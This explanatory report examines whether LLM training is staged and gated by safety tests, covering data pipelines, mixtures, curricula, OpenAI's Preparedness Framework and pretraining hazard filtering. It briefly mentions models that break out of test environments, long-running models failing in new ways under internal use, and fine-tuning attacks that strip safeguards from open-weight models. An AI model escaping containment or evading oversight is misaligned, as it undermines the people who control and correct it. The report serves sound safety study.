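# Is the training of large language models staged and supervised, or open exposure to data?

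## How is a language model trained, and what would count as supervised escalation?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts and continues text. It uses a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers start with random values and let an algorithm adjust them, first using a very large body of text, then example answers, then the results of tasks that the model attempts. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the finished models to build chatbots, as well as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer with little help.

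A model's abilities come from training rather than design, so developers have to test it to find out what it can do. Some abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, could cause serious harm. There are two common accounts of how developers deal with this. In the first, called "supervised escalation" here, they raise the model's ability in steps and check it at each step before taking the next. In the second, they train the model on nearly all the data they can collect, and rely on later tuning and checks before release to make it safe to use.

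### From random parameters to release

Before any training, software cuts text into tokens, keeping common words whole and splitting rarer ones into pieces. In an example from the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a subword tokenizer keeps "beautiful" as one token and splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den".

Pretraining, the first and longest phase, consists of one exercise repeated trillions of times. The model receives a run of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "Leiden is beautiful in", a half-trained model might give "summer" a probability of 0.2. The penalty, which engineers call the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token: −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The algorithm then works backwards through the network and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered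 the loss. If the probability of "summer" rises to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. What engineers watch is the average over all N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token t, given all tokens before t)

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, so lowering the average loss is the same as raising the probability the model gives the whole text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this loss. A model with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens does no better than guessing evenly among them, so its loss is about 11.5 and its perplexity about 100,000. During training, the model learns whatever in grammar, chemistry or programming helps it predict the next token, without anyone teaching it these subjects.

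Developers of leading models rarely publish their loss, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the point at which models began to consistently resolve long-standing open problems in mathematics. All three were measured on a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI had held out of training. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability assigned to the true next token rose only from 37 to 47 per cent across this range, despite the large difference in ability.

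A falling loss shows that a model is improving but gives little idea of what it is getting better at. In a list of drawbacks reproduced in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity corresponds to no particular task, that its lowest possible value is unknown, and that it misses gains made after pretraining, especially those from letting a model reason at length before it answers. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, score nearly the same. Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because loss is averaged per token and different tokenizers split the same text into different pieces. Two equally good models can therefore have different losses.

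Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Most developers now follow it with mid-training, a shorter phase in which the model keeps predicting the next token, but on selected material. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this phase as strengthening chosen skills, such as mathematics, coding and the handling of long documents, while keeping enough general text in the mixture to preserve the model's existing abilities. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) puts the first stage of OLMo 2, an openly documented model family, at about 5 trillion tokens, and each mid-training run of its 7-billion-parameter version at 50 billion. Such figures are mostly missing for the leading commercial models. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues,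 2026), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, says that frontier models now include mid-training and that developers have published little about how they build it.

The rest of training is called post-training, and it begins with fine-tuning on example answers. People or other models write good replies to requests, and the model learns to predict those replies token by token. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that GPT-type models use the same loss function here as in pretraining; only the data differ.

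In a reinforcement learning (RL) run, the model attempts a task instead of copying text, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to favor attempts that scored well. The method is useful because judging an answer is often easier than writing one, and because the run generates its own training data. Developers therefore cannot read the data beforehand. How far RL adds new abilities, and how far it brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, is discussed later.

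*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the training sequence as M_post[M_mid[M_pre[M_rand]]], meaning that a random model goes through pretraining, then mid-training, then post-training. Each phase starts from the parameters produced by the previous one. The names of the phases are not standardized, however. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, mid-training is the first part of post-training. It uses roughly 60 billion tokens of instruction data and is followed by fine-tuning and RL. A rule requiring a test "before post-training" would therefore apply at different points for different developers.

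Throughout training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at one moment. A checkpoint lets them go back after a fault, compare two moments of a run, or give a partly trained model to someone else for testing. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes training a small open model on 11 trillion tokens, mentions that the team restarted a run after the first trillion, so stopping is an ordinary part of the work, at least at that size.

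A model goes through further stages between its last checkpoint and public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company contains the model in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). During internal deployment, the company's staff use the model for real work, and the company tests the model's alignment (whether it pursues what its developers intend) and monitors it closely. During external deployment, customers use the model, and the company adds protections against misuse. A company can therefore use a capable model internally well before anyone outside can try it.

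### Two meanings of "supervised"

In machine learning, "supervised" is a technical term for training on inputs paired with correct answers, called labels, such as photographs labeled "cat" or "dog". The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make its outputs match the labels. Fine-tuning on example answers is supervised in this sense. Pretraining is self-supervised. It needs no human labeling because each token serves as the label for the tokens before it.

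In this report's question, "supervised" means that people follow the growth of a model's abilities and can stop it. Training can be supervised in this sense without being supervised in the technical sense, and vice versa. A developer could halt a self-supervised pretraining run ten times to test for dangerous skills, while a team could put a model through supervised fine-tuning without anyone asking what it had become able to do. The Laguna report describes how one person from outside the core post-training team ran the first imitation-learning stages of the smaller model without needing to coordinate with colleagues, although the company's tools kept a full record of every run. This arrangement was efficient, but it doesn't show whether anybody had to approve the next stage.

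Another kind of monitoring fits neither sense neatly. Hugging Face describes loss spikes, debugging at two in the morning and small experiments before every change to the recipe. People oversee such a run very closely, but they are looking for waste and malfunction, and the loss curve can look normal while the model learns something dangerous.

### Curriculum, filter and gate

Four practices can each make training look staged, and only two of them involve permission.

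A curriculum is the order in which a model sees its training data. Mo and colleagues describe the usual version, in which a model trains first on broad and noisy text and later on more demanding and informative examples, because this makes learning more efficient. The schedule does not depend on what the model has become able to do.

Before training, developers filter out documents that are of poor quality, contain answers to the tests on which the model will later be scored, or have sensitive content. Filtering may well make the finished model less dangerous, but once the data are fixed, it gives nobody a reason to stop training.

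A gate on training allows a run to continue, or a new one to start, only if somebody has shown specified evidence of safety. OpenAI described something like this in August 2026, when it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its largest planned RL run would stay on hold while it established more evidence of alignment.

Restricting access to a model controls how it is used, not how it is trained. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that staff had seen a long-running model fail in new ways during limited internal use. The company's earlier tests had not caught these failures. In response to what staff saw, the company paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access.

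OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) contains both kinds of gate, set at two capability thresholds. If a model reaches "High", the company will not deploy it until the risks have been sufficiently reduced. If a model reaches "Critical", the company also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The stricter level is needed because a model that can break out of its test environment, or that a thief can copy, is dangerous even before release, and a gate on access does not reduce that danger.

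### Four marks of a gate on training

Developers use words like "checkpoint", "review" and "stage" freely, so it helps to have a test for when a pause in training is a gate. A real one has

1. a threshold that the developer stated beforehand;
2. a measurement taken before the model crosses it;
3. someone with the authority to stop the run;
4. a consequence that follows from the result.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compares developers' published policies. The elements they share include conditions for halting development, the timing of evaluations (before deployment, during training and after deployment) and arrangements for accountability. The details differ a good deal between policies.

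Two invented runs illustrate the marks. Run A goes from easy to hard. Its developer plans 7 trillion tokens of general web text, then 2 trillion of code and mathematics, then 1 trillion of long and difficult documents. The mixture changes when the token count reaches each planned total. Engineers watch the loss around the clock and, if it jumps, return to an earlier checkpoint.

Run B uses the same 10 trillion tokens in shuffled order. Before training starts, the developer plans in writing to save a checkpoint after every trillion tokens, fine-tune a copy and test that copy on a fixed series of hacking tasks. It judges that its present security would be inadequate for a model that solves 40 per cent of them, so it will halt at 20 per cent in case the score jumps between two tests. A safety officer outside the research team can order the halt. At 6 trillion tokens the copy solves 12 per cent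 of the tasks, and at 7 trillion it solves 23 per cent. The run stops, and resumes once stronger safeguards have passed their own test.

| | Run A | Run B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold stated beforehand | Amounts of data only | 20 per cent of the hacking tasks |
| Measurement before crossing | Loss, which gives no reading of hacking skill | A test after every trillion tokens |
| Authority to stop | Engineers, for technical faults | Safety officer |
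| Consequence | None that depends on ability | Halt until the safeguards pass |

Run A has three visible stages and no gate. Run B has a gate and no curriculum whatever.

Small changes would stop Run B from counting as supervised escalation. If the developer had recorded the 23 per cent score and carried on regardless, it would have been monitoring its model, which has some value, but the score would not have affected what it did next. If it had changed the threshold to 30 per cent after seeing the score, the threshold would not have been set in advance. The officer's independence also matters, and real arrangements often provide less of it than this invented one. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership may accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

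Measurement is probably the hardest part to get right. A half-trained model may fail a task that it would manage after proper post-training, so testing a checkpoint after a quick fine-tune can understate the abilities the run is about to produce. For this reason, METR lists full elicitation, an effort to bring out everything a model can do, among the common elements. The loss is always available and takes little compute to measure, but it can't replace the test unless developers know which abilities appear at which value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development quoted by thezvi, observes that nobody predicted this for OpenAI's loss curve.

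### What evidence would favour each picture?

Much of what developers publish fits "raised in steps" and "shown everything, corrected later" equally well. Under either description, developers could use selected data late in training, have engineers watch a run, and carry out a long list of tests before release.

Evidence of supervised escalation would be a written threshold dated before the run, test results from intermediate checkpoints and, most importantly, a case in which a developer stopped, scaled down or delayed a run because of a test result. Several such cases would be much stronger evidence than one, since a single halt after an embarrassing incident may be a reaction rather than a regular practice.

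Training would look more like open exposure if developers pretrained models on a broad mixture of data ordered for efficiency, began dangerous-capability evaluations only when a model was nearly finished, and used safeguards that act mainly on behaviour and access. Pachocki comes close to describing the whole field this way. He says developers train a predictor on a very large corpus, and their many other methods are "mostly *harnessing* the intelligence" that this simple process yields. He also proposes that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until monitoring has improved, which suggests that the industry does not yet have such limits.

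The answer may differ by phase. A developer might pretrain without any gate but hold back a large RL run until it has evidence of safety. Training would then be partly open exposure and partly supervised escalation.

A policy shows what a company has promised, and a blog post or system card (the report published with a model on its tests and safeguards) shows what it says it did. Confirming this requires access to the training runs themselves. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports a first step towards such access from November 2026. OpenAI agreed to give outside assessors material such as checkpoints, training data and source code, depending on what each evaluation needs. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is to analyse them during training runs, and METR is to examine alignment and monitoring with a focus on OpenAI's largest RL run. Their reports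 have not yet been published.

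## How is the training data chosen, and does its order follow a plan?

In the training runs that developers have described in detail, the order of the data follows a plan. The model first trains on trillions of tokens from a broad mixture, and the most carefully selected material comes near the end. The developers cite test scores and cost as reasons for this order. In describing these phases, they mention no safety test that the model had to pass before moving to the next phase.

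Most of the evidence comes from three training recipes. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) describes a model with about 1 trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for any one token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the Allen Institute for AI's models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and comes with the data, code and intermediate checkpoints. *daVinci-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does much the same for a model of 3 billion parameters.

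### From web crawl to training set

Developers throw away most of what they collect. The web text for Olmo 3 comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ettinger and colleagues took 104 snapshots of it, containing 252.6 billion documents, and extracted the readable text from the page code. They then used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and anything not in English.

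Much of what remained was copies. To find exact copies, software computes a hash of each document, a short code that is the same for identical texts. It then looks for near-copies, such as an article that appears on two sites under different headers. A last pass cut long passages that recur across the collection, which removed 14 per cent of the remaining text but few whole documents. Microsoft AI warns that large models tend to memorise repeated text instead of learning the ideas behind it.

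| Olmo 3 web text | Documents left | Share of the crawl |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw crawl | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| After simple filters | 38.8 billion | 15% |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| Used in pretraining | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

The 9.7 billion documents contain 8.14 trillion tokens. The final mixture takes 4.51 trillion tokens of web text from this pool, counting some of the best documents several times. The raw crawl has no published token count, so the table gives shares of documents rather than tokens.

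Microsoft cut its data just as steeply. Its own crawler fetched about 1.2 trillion pages, and filters for company policy, adult content and blocked sites left 794 billion. Removing exact copies left 423 billion, and removing near-copies left 73.4 billion pages in English and 116.5 billion in other languages. The company then dropped the 70 per cent of English pages its quality model scored lowest, applied further rules about wording and punctuation, and kept about 4.6 billion pages of general English text. Pages on science and programming go through separate pipelines, partly because standard extraction tools lose equations and code. For science pages, a language model marks each section "keep" or "remove" but cannot add any words.

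In this work, "quality" means only how useful a document is for training. Ettinger and colleagues trained a small classifier using explanatory answers and chatbot conversations as examples of good text, and ordinary web pages as examples of bad. A document scores well if it resembles the good examples. A second classifier sorts documents into 24 topics, each divided into 20 quality levels, which gives 480 bins to draw from. Microsoft's quality model scores documents on educational value, factual accuracy, writing and reasoning content, among other things. Microsoft also passes the whole corpus through privacy and safety filters, and the next section discusses the removal of hazardous content.

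### Choosing the mixture

After cleaning, developers decide how much of each source to use. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained many models of 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens, with the sources mixed in different proportions. For every test task they fitted a formula that predicts a model's score from its mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average score. They also limited how often any source could repeat. Within each topic they favoured better documents, and in one example they discard the bottom 40 per cent and use the top 5 per cent seven times.

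Microsoft wrote its priorities into a single number, which it tried to make as small as possible:

target = 0.5 × coding + 0.175 × STEM + 0.175 × mathematics + 0.1 × general knowledge + 0.05 × multilingual

Each term is the model's average loss on private test texts in that category, measured against a fixed reference model. As expected with half the weight on coding, code makes up 54.6 per cent of the 30 trillion pretraining tokens, while general web text makes up only 14.9 per cent. High-quality mathematics is scarce, at about 300 billion tokens, so the model trains on it more than five times on average.

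Small experiments don't always predict what happens in a large run. For an earlier generation of models, Microsoft trained two with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens each, one on a mixture heavy in science and one on a mixture heavy in code. The science-heavy mixture had done better on science text in small trials, and it also led early in the large run. Midway through, the code-heavy model overtook it on science text. Microsoft suspects the cause was two science sources with many near-copies and little variety, which made up 11.8 per cent of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3 per cent of the code-heavy one.

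Developers disagree most about synthetic data, meaning text that a language model has written or rewritten. Microsoft uses none in pretraining or mid-training and tries to remove machine-written pages from its crawl, because it believes that a model which imitates other models is harder to steer and less robust. Ettinger and colleagues keep question-and-answer material out of Olmo 3's pretraining, but about 58 per cent of its mid-training tokens come from sources they label synthetic. These sources include reasoning traces produced by OpenAI's models. Question-and-answer text, which is largely synthetic, makes up 70 per cent of daVinci-LLM's last trillion training tokens.

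### Three recipes, phase by phase

| Phase | Tokens | Data | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **MAI-Thinking-1:** pretraining | 30 trillion | 55% code, 21% science and mathematics | Broad ability, with priority for code and reasoning |
| Mid-training 1 | 3.4 trillion | Science and mathematics rise to 35%; longer sequences | A strong base for RL on reasoning |
| Mid-training 2 | 150 billion | Same mixture, still longer sequences | Long inputs at low cost |
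| **Olmo 3 32B:** pretraining | 5.5 trillion | 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% code | Uses only sources large enough to matter at this scale |
| Mid-training | 2 runs of 100 billion, merged | Mathematics, code, questions, instructions, reasoning traces, selected web text | Raise chosen skills and prepare for post-training |
| Context extension | 100 billion | 34% long documents, 66% mid-training data | Handle long inputs without losing skill on short ones |
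| **daVinci-LLM:** stage 1-1 | 4 trillion | 68% web pages | Stable training and fluent language |
| Stage 1-2 | 2 trillion | 55% web pages, more code and science | Stronger reasoning, since general knowledge had levelled off |
| Stage 2-1 | 1 trillion | 30% each of questions, code and science | Shifting the proportions of raw text no longer helped enough |
| Stage 2-2 | 1 trillion | 70% questions and answers | Push reasoning further |

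(An appendix to the Microsoft report gives 140 billion tokens for its last phase rather than 150 billion.)

A model's ability can jump in a very short part of its training. Olmo 3 32B scored 48.4 on a group of mathematics tests after pretraining, which took about six weeks. It scored 69.7 after mid-training, which took about a day and a half, including merging and evaluations. The 7-billion-parameter version's score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 over the same stage. A schedule like Run B's in the previous section, with a test after every trillion tokens, could easily miss mid-training entirely. Scores can also fall during training, as when context extension lowered the larger model's mathematics score to 61.4.

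Ettinger and colleagues chose the mid-training data by trial. They trained a model briefly on 5 billion tokens from a candidate source mixed with 5 billion of web text, and usually compared it with a model that had continued training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Sources that helped went into full trials of 100 billion tokens, run in five rounds. These trials showed a trade-off between skills. Models trained on a mixture with more mathematics, code and reasoning scored higher on those subjects and lower on general questions, so the team settled on a compromise.

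### Annealing and context extension

Annealing means lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, usually while improving the data. The learning rate controls how far each update moves a parameter. In the simplest form of the algorithm,

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

where the gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter. Large steps make quick progress early on, but they also make the model jump about as each batch of text pulls it in a slightly different direction. Smaller steps let it settle. Microsoft's rate falls from 0.0002 to 0.00002 during pretraining, then to 0.00001 in the first mid-training phase, and stays at 0.000001 in the second.

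Many teams use a learning-rate schedule called warmup-stable-decay. As *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes it, the rate rises from zero to a peak, stays there for a long period and then falls back to zero. The loss drops more slowly at first than under the older cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout, but it catches up quickly once the rate starts to fall. Developers tend to put their best data in that final stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) calls this "late-stage curriculum training" and credits it with significant gains on many tests.

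The combination of learning-rate schedule and data seems to matter more than either one alone. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) first compares schedules on a model of 0.1 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, and finds little difference between them by the end. It then tests cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules, each with and without extra curated data in the last 10 per cent of training. Warmup-stable-decay with curated data gave the best score of the four, 38.10. With the cosine schedule, the curated data made the result slightly worse. The report suggests that the learning rate may have been too low by then for the model to adapt to the change in data.

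If the best documents come last and the updates are smallest at the end, the model learns least from the documents that the developer values most. *Puro-2B* (2026) tries to avoid this by holding the learning rate constant near the end and averaging the parameters of six late checkpoints, which partly replaces the settling effect of a falling rate. *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025) uses a similar method, ending its curriculum runs at a learning rate 100 times higher than in its baseline. However, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports experiments in which averaging neighbouring checkpoints did not reliably beat the best individual ones.

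Context extension teaches a model to handle longer inputs. Training on long sequences takes a lot of compute, so developers train mostly on short ones and increase the length late in training. Microsoft's model trains on sequences of 16,384 tokens, then 65,536, then 262,144 (very roughly 200,000 English words). In a smaller experiment, most of the improvement on long code came within the first 1 to 10 per cent of the extension steps. Microsoft concludes that the model already had the abilities it needed and was mainly adjusting to unfamiliar positions in the text.

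Developers extend a model's context at different points in training. According to Ettinger and colleagues, this happened before mid-training for Llama 3.1, after mid-training for Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, and only after supervised fine-tuning for GLM 4.5. Developers seem to choose the order based on cost and convenience, since there is no agreed sequence in which models should learn abilities.

### Does "easy first" help?

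The idea that a network should start with easy material is much older than large language models. In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in artificial sentences. It failed when he gave it the full set, including nested clauses, from the beginning, but succeeded when he started with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded when he limited its memory at first and let it grow. In 2009 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues named the approach "curriculum learning" and reported that it improved shape recognition and the performance of a small language model whose vocabulary grew during training.

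Evidence from pretraining is less clear. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) compares five ways of ordering the data and six measures of text difficulty. It finds that an easy-to-hard order can work as a warm-up, which is a weaker claim than saying the whole run should follow that order.

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares Pythia models, a family built for research on training, trained on data in random order and under three curricula based on linguistic difficulty. All the models passed through the same sequence of learning phases during training. The curricula made training steadier in the smaller models, but this advantage shrank as the models grew, so the method may help little at the scale of commercial systems. Sorting documents by difficulty also partly sorts them by source, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

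Other experiments have a similar weakness. Index SLM's best run had more curated data at the end, so its gain may come partly from the content of the data and not only from its order. The same is true of Olmo 3's jump in mathematics, because mid-training introduced new data. A fair test of order would train two models on the same data in different orders. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* calls for such comparisons and warns that a successful overall scheme does not show that curriculum order is better in general. It also reports that the ranking of training schemes can reverse during training, as happened with Microsoft's two mixtures.

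The phases in the three recipes are ordered mostly for reasons other than putting easy material first. Ettinger and colleagues hold back small, valuable sources until mid-training because these would have little effect among trillions of other tokens. They hold back question-and-answer data partly because it raises test scores so much that it would obscure the effect of everything else.

### No phase waited for a safety test

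None of the three accounts of pretraining, mid-training and context extension describes a phase that begins only after a safety test. Microsoft lists the tokens, sequence length and learning rate for each phase, and cites performance and cost as reasons for moving to the next. Ettinger and colleagues chose the mid-training data based on scores on mathematics, code and general questions.

Qin and colleagues come closest to choosing the next step based on the model's progress. They tested checkpoints every 5,000 steps (about 84 billion tokens at the full batch size) on 19 benchmarks of general knowledge, code and science. General knowledge levelled off within the first trillion tokens while code and science kept improving, and they used these results to adjust the data mixture. They changed the data because scores had stopped rising, whereas a safety gate stops a run because a score has risen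 too far.

Microsoft reports that testers attacked the model throughout development to find its weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. The stated aim was to fix problems before release, so red-teaming was a check on the finished product rather than a condition for continuing to train.

This evidence may not apply to the most capable models. A developer has little reason to put a safety gate in the training of a 3-billion-parameter research model that will be weaker than many models already free to download. MAI-Thinking-1 is a better test, since Microsoft considers it competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of benchmarks, but it is one model from one company. Developers may also run tests that they don't report.

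Tests on a half-trained model can understate its abilities, and Ettinger and colleagues found that a checkpoint's scores also depend heavily on the learning rate. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they could periodically anneal a copy and test it. This took too much compute for the 32-billion-parameter model, so they averaged four checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart.

### What closed developers disclose

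Companies with the most capable models usually say much less about their data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies out of 100 on what they publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 edition added questions and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

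However, developers have disclosed little about their data since at least 2023. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* records poor scores on data in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives two examples of a broader decline in transparency: Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was significantly late in releasing its documents for Gemini 2.5.

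Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, they list the main types of source, including the largest public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains. The Act calls for broad summaries rather than technically detailed ones, so that copyright holders and others can see what kinds of material were used. A company could complete the whole template without revealing the order in which it used the data or whether it tested the model between phases.

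In its detailed report, Microsoft gives the number of tokens in each category but withholds the full list of datasets and suppliers, citing privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons. So outsiders can study its recipe but cannot check it the way they can check Olmo 3's, whose training data and checkpoints are public.

Open recipes are a fair guide to the general shape of closed ones. The three developers separately arrived at a broad first phase followed by more selective ones, and NVIDIA researchers say that frontier models now include mid-training (see the previous section). The proportions are much harder to infer, because even these three developers disagree about a major choice like the use of synthetic text, and Microsoft's experience with its two mixtures shows that a result can change with scale. Open recipes are even weaker evidence about safety gates, because the models that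 would most need a gate are the ones whose training is least public.

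## Is dangerous knowledge kept out of the training data?

Several developers say they remove some dangerous material before pretraining, mostly text about biological and chemical weapons. They publish little about how much they remove or what difference it makes. The best public evidence comes from experiments on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. In those experiments, filtering made models clearly worse at the targeted subject, and the effect usually survived later fine-tuning better than safeguards added after pretraining. Filtering alone didn't help when the prompt contained the missing information.

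Unlike the quality filtering described in the previous section, hazard filtering often removes good documents. A hazard filter might remove a careful paper on how a virus spreads between mammals, even though the paper would score highly for quality.

### How a hazard filter works

Checking trillions of tokens with a strong language model would cost too much, so developers can split the work into two stages. A fast screen checks every document, and a slower classifier checks only the ones the screen flags. Developers then remove every document the classifier scores above a cut-off.

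O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, screened pretraining documents for 6,178 terms that a language model had picked out of papers on biology relevant to biological threats. Documents containing two or more of the terms went to a classifier, a small language model that they had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. Almost 92 per cent of pretraining documents passed the screen and needed no further check, so the whole process added less than 1 per cent to the compute used for training.

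A lower cut-off makes the classifier flag more of the hazardous documents, but also more of the harmless ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 documents in a collection of 1 million are hazardous. The screen flags 98 per cent of the hazardous documents and 8 per cent of the harmless ones, so it sends 980 + 79,920 = 80,900 documents to the classifier. With a high cut-off, the classifier flags 90 per cent of the hazardous documents it receives and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. With a low cut-off, it flags 99 per cent of the hazardous ones and 20 per cent of the harmless ones.

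| | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Hazardous share of removed text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High cut-off | 118 | 1,598 | 36% |
| Low cut-off | 30 | 15,984 | 6% |
| No classifier (remove all flagged documents) | 20 | 79,920 | 1% |

Lowering the cut-off removes 88 more hazardous documents but also 14,386 more harmless ones, or about 163 harmless documents for each hazardous one. Hazardous text is so rare here that even a 2 per cent false-alarm rate removes more harmless text than hazardous. Much of the harmless text lost is probably about related subjects such as ordinary medicine and biology, because these share the most vocabulary with the hazardous text.

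Published accuracy figures need the same care. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the keyword screen found 98 per cent of the target documents, and 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were targets. But more than a third of the test documents were targets. Targets are much rarer in a web crawl, so a far larger share of the flagged documents would be harmless.

### What happened to models trained on filtered data

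O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document that the keyword screen flagged, about 8 per cent of documents in pretraining and 9 per cent in a shorter final phase. A third had the same filtered pretraining data as the second, but in the final phase they kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared, and so removed only about 5 per cent. They repeated some of the remaining text so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

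To measure the effect, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless but related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the questions right, against 25 per cent for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that three other language models could all answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. They also ran a second version, in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare the options.

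| Score (%) | Unfiltered | Keyword screen throughout | Classifier in final phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Threat-related biology, answers rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they could not compare answer options. On multiple-choice questions, they beat chance by around 10 points, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for spotting a plausible answer.

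Open-weight models need a harder test because anyone can download their parameters and train them further. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on up to 305 million tokens of threat-related biology text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this training, while earlier safeguards added after pretraining consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic. It quickly stopped working even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

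They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than compute, and note that WMDP's datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. That obstacle would matter less to a well-funded state laboratory than to an amateur.

Filtering failed when researchers supplied the missing knowledge in the prompt. They used another language model to write 1,000 questions, each answerable from the abstract of a biology paper, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract. None of the defences they tested, alone or combined, held up when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied text in the prompt.

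Anthropic's experiment produced a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) targeted text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing would give 25. Anthropic describes this as a 33 per cent reduction because it measures the lead over guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. Chen and colleagues give the model's size only as "medium" and leave fine-tuning attacks to future work.

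Chen and colleagues' comparison of six classification methods also shows how hard it is to judge a filter before training a model on its output. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified their test documents best, but adding it as a second stage slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that their test documents, which language models had written, were too unlike real web pages.

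Filtering whole documents also misses short pieces of hazardous text inside harmless documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. They therefore filtered individual tokens, either hiding them from the model or preventing it from learning to predict them. Their models were too small to test for real weapons knowledge, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

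The largest model trained with token filtering had 1.8 billion parameters. On medical articles, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

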